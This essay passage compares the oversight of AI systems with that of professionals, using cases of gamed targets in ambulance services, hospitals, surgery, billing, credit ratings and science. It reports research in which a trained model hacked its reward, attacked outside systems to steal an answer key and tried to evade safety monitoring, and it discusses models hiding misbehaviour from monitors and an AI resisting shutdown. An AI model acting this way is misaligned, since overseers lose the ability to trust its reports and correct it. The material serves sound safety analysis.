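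Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the test is acceptable, worked better. If a model cheats against instructions and earns a reward, the update makes both cheating and ignoring instructions more likely. If the instructions permit the exploit, the model earns the same reward while following them, so training is less likely to strengthen disobedience.

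Inoculation limits the spread of bad conduct to other situations, but it does not make the judge more accurate, and the model still learns the exploit. Researchers understand little about why it works. Later work has found gaps in the protection, and Anthropic's own researchers recommend using it alongside other defences. There is still little evidence that the protection lasts through long training of more capable models.

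Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested the danger on a larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). They trained an Opus-sized model on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model attacked computer systems outside the test to steal an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack, so the training probably caused the attacks.

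The model appeared well behaved in evaluations that had no evident grader or no harmful act that would raise the score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the task. The 2025 study did report sabotage of safety research, and the difference remains unexplained. Qi and colleagues chose environments with known flaws to approximate what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking, so their result is closer to a warning about that situation than to a description of the models Anthropic sells.

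For professional oversight, where the model misbehaved matters more than how badly. Ordinary behavioural tests gave little indication that anything was wrong with it. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI alignment, distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. Colleagues often have good evidence that a human researcher is mostly trying to do good work, so their review of the work itself doesn't have to be perfect. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system. Good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of good faith elsewhere, because a model's conduct can change when a grader appears.

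### Seeking approval and avoiding a penalty

The systems in these experiments were mostly trained to get a good score, whereas malpractice law only penalises. The experiments therefore test only indirectly whether such a regime would hold.

Scoring approved work 1 and the rest 0 trains a system the same way as scoring them 0 and −1, because the gradient update subtracts a baseline. The important difference is how the judge treats work he cannot assess. If he rewards only work he approves, an unconvincing report scores low, so training favours whatever makes reports convincing. If he penalises only failures he recognises, a report he cannot fault passes, so training doesn't favour making it any more persuasive.

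If avoiding the penalty were the only source of reward, training would favour careful work and undetected shortcuts about equally, apart from the effects that Moya and colleagues analysed. But a developer who wants useful reports must also reward something else, such as speed or favourable ratings, which restores the gain from cutting corners.

The programming task in Wen and colleagues' experiment is the closest of these tests to a minimum standard. Any program that passed two easy tests earned the full reward, however many harder tests it failed. Training against that rule raised approval by more than 14 points with little gain in correctness. But Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. The length limit alone may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read.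 Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this part of the experiment with the faults fixed, so its result is one of the least certain, although it is the most relevant.

According to Rogero's review, Alibaba's Qwen team monitored its coding agents for known patterns of cheating during training and penalised them, which made cheating less common but did not end it. When the team blocked certain commands, agents tried others. The remedy with the broadest support in the review is making tests harder to exploit, which most sources agree reduces cheating. But this requires someone to know where the weaknesses are, which is harder when the capability gap is wide.

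Penalties can also backfire, because training against a monitor can teach a system to hide the behaviour the monitor looks for.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct partly reassuring. The model cheated openly and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and OpenAI's monitoring caught enough of this for the company to report it. OpenAI also disclosed that its GPT-5.6 models go beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. It had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, which reduced the pressure to hide intentions there. METR infers that worse tendencies would probably have come to light too.

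The inference is reasonable for this model but offers little reassurance about later ones. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to evade detection. Without deep access to the developer's internal systems, an outside evaluator testing a model before release cannot tell whether it misbehaves less or has learned to evade detection.

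## How professionals have gamed the measures they are judged by

METR's difficulty in telling good behaviour from better concealment is familiar in public services. Bevan and Hood (2006) explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that when a hospital reports that it has met its targets, the government cannot tell from the report whether the hospital is doing well in every respect, has neglected whatever the targets leave out, or has managers who met a target in a way that defeats its purpose or altered the figures.

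This history is the main evidence for the reply that professionals game their regimes too. Governments and professions kept measuring anyway, closed some of the loopholes, and perhaps got better work than they would have without the measures. The strength of the reply depends on who looked for ways around each measure, how fast those ways spread, what limited the gaming, and whether the measure still served its purpose.

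### The eight-minute ambulance target

In 1996 the British government decided that by 2001 ambulances in England and Wales should reach 75% of category A calls (emergencies that may be immediately life-threatening) within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin trace the medical case for this target to a study of Scottish patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. Of these patients, 6% survived to go home, and the study estimated that 8% would have if help had come within eight minutes and 10% if it had come within five.

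Only England attached serious consequences to the target. From 2002, each English ambulance service received a yearly rating of zero to three stars, which newspapers reported widely. A service that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time got no stars, and its chief executive could lose their job. The threat was credible because 12 hospitals had received no stars in the first hospital ratings in 2001, and six of their chief executives had lost their jobs. The Welsh government also published its results but censured nobody. When the Welsh service missed the target, ministers lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, and the service missed those targets too.

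Bevan and Hamblin counted how many English services met each of four standards. There were 32 services in the first year, before the ratings covered them, and 31 afterwards.

| Standard | Weight in the star rating | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
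| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ten more services met the eight-minute target in the first year of ratings alone. Over the same period, performance on the standard that carried no weight in the ratings hardly changed. Performance on the minor target got worse after the first year, although a change of definition makes the last figure in that row hard to compare with the others. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts roughly this pattern when an employer rewards some tasks more strongly than others. The overall effect may not have been harmful, since the patients who gained were the ones most likely to die.

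Elsewhere in the UK, services were still reaching fewer than 60% of category A calls in time by the middle of the decade. Spending does not explain the difference, since the Welsh service spent more per head than rural services in England and performed worse. But Bevan and Hamblin can't separate the effect of public embarrassment from that of the threat to managers' jobs, because England introduced both together.

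### Real gains and altered records

Some of the improvement in English ambulance response times was false. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, which reviewed the quality of English health services, plotted how many calls each service had answered at each response time. In an accurate record, the number of calls falls gradually as the times get longer. Several services instead had a spike at exactly eight minutes and a gap just after it. The inspectors used the calls that took seven to eight minutes to predict how many should have taken eight to nine, and in most of the suspicious cases the recorded number fell outside the predicted range. In about a third of services, staff had "corrected" late responses to make them look punctual. One service had a spike at every minute, but only because its staff had been rounding the times.

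The inspectors estimated that the largest corrections raised a service's reported performance by at most 6%, while reported performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Altered times therefore can't explain most of the largest gains, though they could explain a larger share of the smaller ones.

Gaming through the definition of an emergency is harder to rule out. Each service decided which emergency calls belonged in category A, and from 2001 to 2005 the share ranged from under 10% in some services to over 50% in others. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if they expected an ambulance to reach it in time, or downgraded it afterwards if the ambulance was late. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

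A small amount of downgrading would greatly improve a service's results. Suppose a service receives 1,000 emergency calls, puts 300 in category A and reaches 180 of those within eight minutes, which is 60%. If its staff later downgrade 60 of the 120 late calls, the service has reached 180 out of 240, or 75%, although no ambulance has arrived sooner. The share of calls in category A, now 24%, looks unremarkable beside other services. The gaming that inspectors could prove was too small to explain the results, and they had no way to measure downgrading, which might have been large enough to explain them.

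Later investigations make the allegations more believable. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one service contacted the health service's fraud investigators, an audit found that six of the 31 services had not recorded response times accurately. In some cases staff had changed the urgency of a call after the job was done. A separate audit of the Wiltshire service found that control-room staff had altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Inspectors had named Wiltshire one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and it had changed its leadership at least twice since.

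Services also made real changes. The London service, previously the slowest in England, went from reaching about 40% of category A calls in time to 75.1% after it reorganised its planning and management. In Essex, new managers bought vehicles and hired more staff. *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, the London School of Economics' own account of Bevan's research, adds that Scotland caught up with England after making managers more accountable for meeting targets. It also lists ambulance response times among the measures that people cannot easily manipulate, which is hard to reconcile with what the inspectors found. More plausibly, it concludes that sanctions tend to backfire when the measure is only a proxy for what matters.

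Managers and control-room staff at each ambulance service found their own ways round the target, by hand, and about a third of services were altering response times within two years of the first star ratings. Inspectors and whistle-blowers limited the practice but did not end it. The government stopped awarding stars after 2005 but kept the eight-minute target. A review that year made the clock start earlier, when the call reached the control room, but it neither clarified what counts as a life-threatening call nor proposed new checks on gaming. Nobody had measured whether more patients survived, so it remained unknown whether the target achieved its medical purpose. Bevan and Hamblin suggest recording how often ambulance crews restarted patients' hearts. If response times fell and that figure did not improve, an overseer would have reason to doubt the times.

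### Targets for hospital waiting times

English hospitals faced similar ratings, and Bevan and Hood compared some of the hospitals' reported results with independent patient surveys. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77% of the patients surveyed said so. Two years earlier the survey figure had been 69%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but if their memories were about equally reliable in both years, care got faster while hospitals overstated how fast it had become.

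Some of the methods hospitals used only wasted effort, such as drafting in extra staff and cancelling operations while the government was measuring performance. Others did harm. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances free for new emergencies. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Its incident records showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

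Hospitals also falsified waiting lists. By March 2003 almost no patient in England had officially waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. When auditors made spot checks at 41 English hospital organisations in 2002, they found errors in the figures at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. An earlier inquiry had found that nine organisations had wrongly adjusted a total of nearly 6,000 patient records, and five of the nine were discovered only because of pressure from outsiders.

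Across such studies, Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations that gamed their targets at between 7% and 33%. They stress that nobody audited the figures systematically, so these are not estimates for the whole health service. They suspect the government preferred not to look for gaming, because evidence of it would have undermined the government's own success. Soviet officials who supervised factories shared the managers' interest in good figures and often knowingly accepted false ones.

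Even so, these rates are far below the toy model's, in which the hidden shortcut ends up in nearly every case. One reason may be that a hospital that falsified its waiting list got a better rating but did not replace the hospitals that kept honest records. Bevan and Hood worry that gaming could still spread, though more slowly, as honest managers see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and begin to game the targets too.

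Bevan and Hood also describe four kinds of people a target has to control. "Saints" volunteer their own failures, and "honest triers" neither volunteer nor hide theirs. "Reactive gamers" share the government's aims but manipulate the figures when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" do not share those aims and manipulate data to conceal what they are doing. Their example of a rational maniac is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998 and who seems to have been able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion.

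A statistical check on deaths in family practices, applied to old records, would have identified Shipman in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt it would have worked at the time, because he would probably have kept his killings below whatever level triggered an alarm, while innocent doctors came under suspicion by chance. Health services cope with people like him mainly because they are rare. Those who reply that professionals game their regimes too are therefore relying largely on the conduct of saints, honest triers and reactive gamers, who want roughly what their overseers want. That conduct is much weaker evidence about an AI system whose aims might be different.

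### Surgeons and the patients they turned away

New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look incompetent. By 1992 New York had the lowest adjusted death rate in the country. Better surgery could explain this, but surgeons can also lower their death rates by declining the patients most likely to die.

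Risk adjustment doesn't stop surgeons from improving their scores by turning away sick patients, because a surgeon who examines a patient can find risks that the formula leaves out. Suppose he operates on 90 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and ten who each have an 11% risk, but the formula puts the risk for those ten at only 6%. He can expect 2 deaths while the formula predicts 1.5, so he appears a third worse than he should be. If he turns the ten away, he can expect 0.9 deaths and the formula also predicts 0.9, so he appears exactly average with the same skill. Chance also makes sick patients risky to accept. Bevan and Hood note that about 2% of bypass patients die, so a single extra death raises the rate of a surgeon who does 100 operations a year by half.

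Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this effect in the records of elderly Americans on Medicare from 1987 to 1994. Earlier studies had followed only patients who had surgery, so they missed anyone a surgeon refused. Dranove and colleagues also followed people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, many of whom might need a bypass. Surgeons have almost no influence over who has a heart attack, and the published rates covered these patients only if they had the operation. The study compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states.

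After the reports began, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill than expected from the trend elsewhere, measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients showed no such decline. Bypass operations became more common overall, but the whole increase was among healthier patients. Treatment also came later, with fewer heart attack patients receiving a bypass or having a blocked artery widened within a day of admission.

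Among sicker heart attack patients, the rate of return to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and the rate of second heart attacks rose by about half a point, from a base of 5.5%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points, but that increase was statistically significant under only one of two assumptions about when the New York reports took effect. Healthier patients benefited slightly. Hospital spending on heart attack patients rose by roughly 3% to 4%, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports had made patients and society worse off in the short run.

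In one survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the reports, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Other surveys found little effect on decisions. The Medicare results also depend on the assumption that nothing else set the two states apart at the time. When Dranove and colleagues compared them only with New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland, the harm to sicker patients remained, but the rise in spending was too small to distinguish from chance.

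The reports did some good. Severely ill heart attack patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which suggests that the information helped match patients to better care. Four New York hospitals began working to improve after their poor results became public, according to an account that Bevan and Hamblin cite. Dranove and colleagues measured only the first few years, and improvements in surgery might have taken longer to appear.

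Individual surgeons in New York could game the published death rates by avoiding risky patients. They already knew which patients were risky, so the practice could spread within a few years without anyone inventing a technique. Emergencies limited it, and so did the teaching hospitals that kept treating the sickest patients. New York kept publishing, and the reported death rate fell, but an overseer who looked only at that rate would have missed the patients who never had surgery.

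### Billing codes and credit ratings

Insurers in the US pay doctors more for visits coded as complex, and doctors write both the claim and most of the evidence insurers use to check it. Doctors therefore always have an opportunity to upcode, or code a visit as more complex than it was. The chance of an audit, the penalties for fraud and doctors' own honesty limit upcoding.

Some doctors now use an ambient AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* compared 698 doctors who adopted one with 867 who did not, measuring their work in relative value units (RVUs), the points on which US doctors' fees depend. Adopters billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07) and 1.81 more per week (0.86 to 2.75). Part of the weekly increase came from about 0.8 more visits a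 week. Insurers rejected the same proportion of claims from both groups.

None of this shows that the extra billing was false. A doctor who forgets to write down half of what he did will undercharge, and a program that records everything would correct that. But the unchanged rejection rate is only weak evidence that the billing was accurate, because an insurer that checks claims against the notes will accept any claim the notes support. Independent recordings of a sample of visits would help settle whether the extra charges were justified.

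*Policy brief*, a paper on AI scribes and a "coding arms race", describes a shift in how companies sell these tools, which they first advertised as a relief from paperwork. When Ambience Healthcare announced new funding in July 2025, it described how its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". Basic transcription has become cheap enough for Doximity to give away, so sellers now compete on how well their notes support higher-value billing codes. If a company adjusted its software to whatever raised revenue, finding notes that pay better would no longer depend on each doctor's ingenuity or conscience. One company could do it for thousands of doctors at once, each of whom might believe the notes were accurate.

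Credit ratings are an earlier case in which professionals automated the search for ways to score well on a measure. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. The agencies showed banks much of how their models worked, so a bank could test a proposed bundle, change the mix of loans and test again until as much of it as possible earned the top grade. Many securities with that grade later collapsed in value, partly because the models relied on data from years when house prices had not fallen nationwide. This resembles extremal Goodhart, since the banks' search produced securities unlike those for which ratings had proved reliable.

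The rating regime survived in the narrow sense that the agencies stayed in business, although in 2010 Congress told US regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules. It had failed within a few years as a guide to which mortgage securities were safe. Anyone who cites human institutions as proof that measures withstand gaming has to say whether they mean that the institution lasted or that its measure stayed reliable.

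### Poor methods without any cheating

In all these cases, somebody knew or could have known that they were improving the figures and not the work. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* that a measure can corrupt a profession even when nobody knows this. Scientists who publish more are more likely to get jobs, run laboratories and train students in their methods. If careless methods produce more publications, those methods spread even when every scientist is honest.

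Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. A study with few participants has low power but is cheap to run, so a scientist can run many and publish those that happen to give a positive result. The psychologist Jacob Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1962, and others have repeated his warning since. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of papers published between 1960 and 2011, mostly in the social and behavioural sciences. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, meaning such studies would miss it about three times in four, and power showed no trend over the period.

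To see whether selection could produce this, they simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, only one in ten of which is true. Each laboratory has a level of effort e between 1 and 100, and its power W is the chance that it recognises a true hypothesis. Its chance of wrongly confirming a false hypothesis is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W) e)

and its chance of starting a new study at each step is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, because careful work takes longer. Journals publish only positive results for new hypotheses. With power held at 0.8, the formulas give the following.

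| Effort | False hypotheses wrongly confirmed | New publications per 100 steps | Share of them that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

At each step of the simulation, one laboratory closes and another founds a successor that copies its methods with small random changes. The founder is the laboratory with the highest accumulated score among ten picked at random. As the simulation runs, effort falls and false findings multiply, even though no laboratory in the model decides to be careless.

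Smaldino and McElreath then added a penalty to their model. Laboratories could repeat each other's published studies, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from the publication. Effort still fell. Making half of all studies replications slowed the decline but did not stop it. For comparison, they cite an estimate that less than 1% of published psychology is ever replicated.

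In the simulated science, careless methods can win even when frequent replication makes careful laboratories better off on average, because only the top scorer in each group of ten passes on its methods. Suppose a careless laboratory has a 50% chance of being caught. In a group of ten such laboratories, the chance that all ten are caught is about one in a thousand, so almost every group contains at least one that escaped, and the top scorer is a laboratory that escaped with a long list of publications. Raising the penalty changes little, because a laboratory that has been caught already scores too low to win. In the toy model of training, by contrast, only the average penalty matters, so a large enough penalty stops any shortcut that is sometimes detected.

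Gradient updates respond to average reward, so they are closer to the toy model. But a developer who trains many versions of a model and keeps the highest scorer is selecting as in the simulation, and may keep a version that cuts corners and happened not to be caught, however heavy the penalty.

Scientists feel no guilt about using a method they believe is sound, so conscience gives little protection here. Smaldino and McElreath suspect that this is common. They cite a study suggesting that psychologists' misunderstandings of statistics mostly make positive results more likely, and that misunderstandings that would harm a career are much rarer. In the toy model, the intrinsic cost m is zero for an error that nobody recognises.

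Two limits of the argument matter for the comparison with AI. The model predicts that methods get worse, but the evidence on statistical power shows only that they failed to improve over five decades. The simulations also ran for a million steps, or around 10,000 laboratory lifetimes, so they show where the selection leads but not how far it could have gone in the few generations since publication counts became important. Competition for posts has grown, though. Evolutionary biologists hired in 2005 by the CNRS, the French national research agency, had published 12.5 papers on average, and those hired in 2013 had published 22.

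The result also depends on what scientists can do besides cut corners. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let the laboratories in a similar model spend effort on theory, which helps them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Selection then favoured careful thinking because it produced more publishable results. High effort returned, and false findings fell to a technical minimum even without replication. Bottman and Oblomkov saw something comparable when training made their language models better at finding bugs, which raised the reward for honest answers.

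Real scientists also earn promotion in ways the simulation omits. Smaldino and McElreath point out that many hiring committees read candidates' work and that scientists care about their peers' esteem, and they think these influences may be enough to keep standards high in some fields. Reading the papers lets a committee judge the research itself, but it takes time and requires someone able to understand the work.

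## Whether AI differs from professionals in degree or in kind

Committees that read candidates' papers help select who remains a scientist, because the candidates they reject may leave the field. Professions therefore shape their members somewhat as training shapes an AI system, though more slowly and with far fewer trials. If those are the only differences, stronger versions of the oversight that professions already use may be enough for AI. They may not be enough if training can also change an AI system in ways that no profession can change its members.

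### Selection and learning among professionals

Medicine selects people through school admissions, exams, hospital promotions and, occasionally, revoked licences. Few of these decisions depend on a doctor's record of complaints, so selection for avoiding sanctions exists but is weak. Smaldino and McElreath's simulations of laboratories suggest that selection can also spread poor methods that nobody meant to encourage.

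Individuals also learn from reward and punishment. A radiologist whose department praises him for speed may gradually stop looking at the edges of the image without ever deciding to. The comparison favours AI in one respect, because a developer chooses what to reward, whereas people find some things rewarding by nature, sometimes including cheating and cruelty.

The two kinds of learning are only loosely alike, however. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that people can pick up a skill from an explanation or a handful of examples, while a language model trains on several orders of magnitude more text than an equally fluent person ever sees. Learning from explanations matters for oversight because a radiologist who hears how a colleague missed a tumour can change his habits before anyone penalises him. The training update needs penalised examples, which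 are scarce when a shortcut is hidden.

Carlier and Davidson report a broader argument by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance. Since the industrial revolution, societies seem to have relied on more and more proxies and optimized them harder and harder, yet life has kept getting better. If this kind of optimization led to disaster as easily as Christiano's gradual catastrophe suggests, some sign of it should have appeared by now.

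This is a general impression of history, not a measurement, and it doesn't show that optimizing proxies caused the improvement. Many individual measures failed along the way, as the mortgage ratings did. Societies could repair or abandon a failed measure because they had other evidence about what it was meant to measure. Patients told surveyors how long they had really waited, and borrowers stopped paying their mortgages. The history is reassuring about AI only if similar evidence arrives in time.

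### How speed affects the outcome

The toy model can test whether a difference in speed matters by itself. If c is the starting share of careful work and h the starting share of the hidden shortcut, the shortcut overtakes careful work after

T = ln(c / h) / (s × (g − dP − m))

rounds, provided its net gain is positive. With the earlier figures, where c is 98%, h is 1% and the net gain is 0.95, a step size of 0.5 gives about 10 rounds. A step size of 0.005 gives about 965.

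A difference of degree can decide whether an oversight regime gets a chance to correct itself. Suppose the hospital has an independent expert re-read 1,000 scans after every 50 rounds. With the larger step size, the hidden shortcut has almost completely replaced careful work before the first audit. With the smaller one, its share has grown from 1% to about 1.3%, so the expert finds about 13 cases and the hospital can start checking the edges of images. If the new check catches more than one in five uses of the shortcut, the shortcut becomes rarer.

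The number of rounds between audits matters as much as the size of each step. At a step size of 0.005, a developer who ran 1,000 updates in a week would still end up with more hidden shortcuts than careful work. A profession that completed one round of selection a year would need most of a millennium to reach the same point. But these step sizes are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured how strongly any profession selects its members.

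Gaming can also spread among people without selection. Staff at English ambulance services foresaw the penalty and soon worked out how to avoid it. A calculation based on selection alone therefore underestimates how quickly professions game a measure.

### Whether training can wear away a conscience

So far the intrinsic cost m has been fixed at zero. If m is fixed at 1 instead, the hidden shortcut becomes rarer, as in the earlier example, whatever the step size. A profession whose members mind cutting corners that much is safe from this shortcut however fast selection works, as long as selection doesn't change how much they mind.

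Any reluctance an AI system has, unlike a doctor's conscience, depends on the same parameters that training adjusts. The basic update ignores this reluctance. Suppose instead that it starts out as strong as a doctor's conscience (m = 1) and that rewarded shortcuts reduce it by 0.01 each round. At a step size of 0.5, the hidden shortcut first falls to about 0.9% of cases, returns to 1% by round 11, and overtakes careful work at about round 49. If the step size and the rate of wear are both a hundred times smaller, the shortcut still overtakes careful work, after about 4,800 rounds. It would not do so if the reluctance stayed fixed at m = 1.

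The best argument that AI differs from professionals in kind is that one training score can both penalise an AI system's carelessness and shape whatever would have made it careful without a penalty. A lawsuit changes what a radiologist expects to lose by being careless, but his concern for patients comes mostly from other sources.

The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Medical training tries to teach values, and Sage and Underhill warn that penalties may crowd out doctors' better motives, which implies that a regime can lower m in people too. The power to change m could also help an overseer. A developer who knew how to reward real candour could give every copy of a model a stronger reluctance to deceive, which no medical school can do for all its graduates.

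Qi and colleagues' experiment supports part of this argument, because training on flawed scores changed their model's conduct well beyond the scored tasks. It doesn't show how the change happened, since the tests recorded only what the model did, not what had previously restrained it. The steady decline of m in the calculation is an assumption.

### Natural selection and selective breeding

People have long disputed whether training would give an AI system anything like a conscience. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare training to natural selection. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a taste for sweet and fatty things led our ancestors to eat healthily, until people invented Oreos and Doritos, which satisfied the taste without being healthy. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to fail to carry over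 in a similar way.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the comparison to honesty in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book. Natural selection had to work within a genome of about 750 megabytes, which left no room for a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors also had to look honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. Making some people really care about honesty was a simple way to meet both constraints. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of numbers after each batch of text. The resulting system can therefore store a vast number of patterns for what to say in which situation, and can look honest without caring about honesty.

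This would explain why a regime that relies on m might work for people and fail for AI, but it is an argument and not a finding. Yudkowsky and Soares say biologists are still exploring guesses about how friendship and honesty evolved, and they accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions. They also argue, in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, that ordinary training data fit "be helpful" and "get people to say you are being helpful" equally well, which is easier to test. Where a developer can establish the truth, as in the experiments that rewarded correct answers, the data can distinguish the two goals.

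Christiano shares much of their concern, and agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately disempowering humanity. But he considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy, because developers can shape training on purpose, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he finds it plausible that the programme would break down only far beyond that range.

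*The Selfish Machine* makes a related argument against Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who predicts that competition among AI systems will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. It argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it, so AI development, which people direct, resembles domestication. Quintin Pope adds in *My objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that evolution could not select against a taste for ice cream in an environment that had none, whereas developers can penalise conduct they don't want.

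Selective breeding also produces unexpected results. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a fictional pessimist and optimist, gives two examples. When a breeder keeps the hens that lay the most eggs in a coop, the hens become more aggressive and make their neighbours less productive. When insects were selected for small populations, they ate larvae instead of breeding less. The optimist replies that a breeder who thought carefully about the selection rule could have foreseen such results. She adds that developers can supervise training as densely as they like, which leaves less room for odd solutions.

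One reply on Yudkowsky and Soares's side uses tigers as an analogy. A tiger's prey are bad at telling orange from green, so its bright orange coat hides it from them, though people find it conspicuous. The prey's eyesight shaped the coat only in the respects that the prey could see.

The tiger example helps clarify where the breeding analogy applies. A breeder watches and chooses, so the analogy fits failures that overseers notice. In the toy model, the hospital eliminates the visible shortcut within three rounds. Nobody chooses the hidden shortcut, but it spreads because it comes with tidier reports, much as the aggression came with the eggs. For hidden errors, training is closer to natural selection, even though the developer designed the reward. A wider capability gap would hide more errors, so training could begin like breeding and gradually become more like natural selection. Neither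 analogy shows how quickly this would happen.

### Errors that every copy shares

A hospital that replaces ten radiologists with ten copies of one model loses the variety in the radiologists' mistakes. Suppose any reader has a 10% chance of a blind spot for a given kind of tumour. If the radiologists' blind spots are independent, the chance that all ten have it is one in ten billion. The ten copies have the same parameters, so the chance that they all have it is 10%. One bad update could also give all of them a blind spot on the same day.

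Human experts share blind spots too, because they learn from the same textbooks and teachers, so the radiologists' true figure would be higher. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the problem will be worse for AI, and give five reasons why errors in AI-written alignment research are likely to be harder to spot than errors in human research. The right-hand column below is not from their paper, and gives the closest equivalent among human experts.

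| Reason | How it hides errors | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training favours work that reviewers approve, so the remaining errors are the ones they miss | Researchers also write to please reviewers, under less pressure |
| Alien mistakes | The errors don't resemble the human ones that reviewers expect | Slight, since colleagues make familiar mistakes |
| Correlated research | Agents share parameters, training processes and data | Schools of thought share methods and assumptions |
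| Volume | Larger bodies of evidence can contain complex links that nobody spots | Large human literatures cause the same trouble |
| Arguments people cannot follow | Nobody can find the flaw | Laypeople face this already, but other experts can usually help them |

Optimisation pressure, correlation and volume look like differences of degree. Alien mistakes and arguments beyond human understanding are closer to differences of kind, because hiring more reviewers of the usual sort would not help much. As an example of an alien mistake, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden objective. The agent puts "scheming" in the name of the test file, where the model might read it. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

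Correlation between pieces of evidence can do the most damage when someone combines them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next AI system is not scheming. Suppose the odds are even beforehand, and each paper doubles the odds that the system is not scheming. Ten independent papers raise those odds to 1,024 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one untested assumption and together count for no more than a single paper, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the probability of scheming is one in three.

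Bowkis and colleagues argue for these five reasons but do not measure them. Of the five, optimisation pressure has the best support from experiments on other tasks, such as Kenton and colleagues' mathematics training. Measurement is needed to establish how strongly the errors of current research agents are correlated, compared with those of human researchers.

Human science has progressed despite shared errors. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light. Physicists gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. But Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on the same process, because one overconfident safety assessment might release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. The hospital is in a better position because, although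 a missed tumour is a disaster for one patient, the administrators can still correct the model if they learn of it.

### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

Shared errors are a problem of detection. Kolt asks what would happen after detection, and whether incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, would work on AI agents at all.

Incentives rely on a person's self-interest, and Kolt, as noted above, doubts that AI systems have an interest in money. Developers might give them one, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an AI system that cared about its own resources would have conflicts of interest with the people it worked for, which agency law is meant to prevent. Similarly, an AI system that valued its freedom might fear confinement, but it would also have a reason to resist being switched off.

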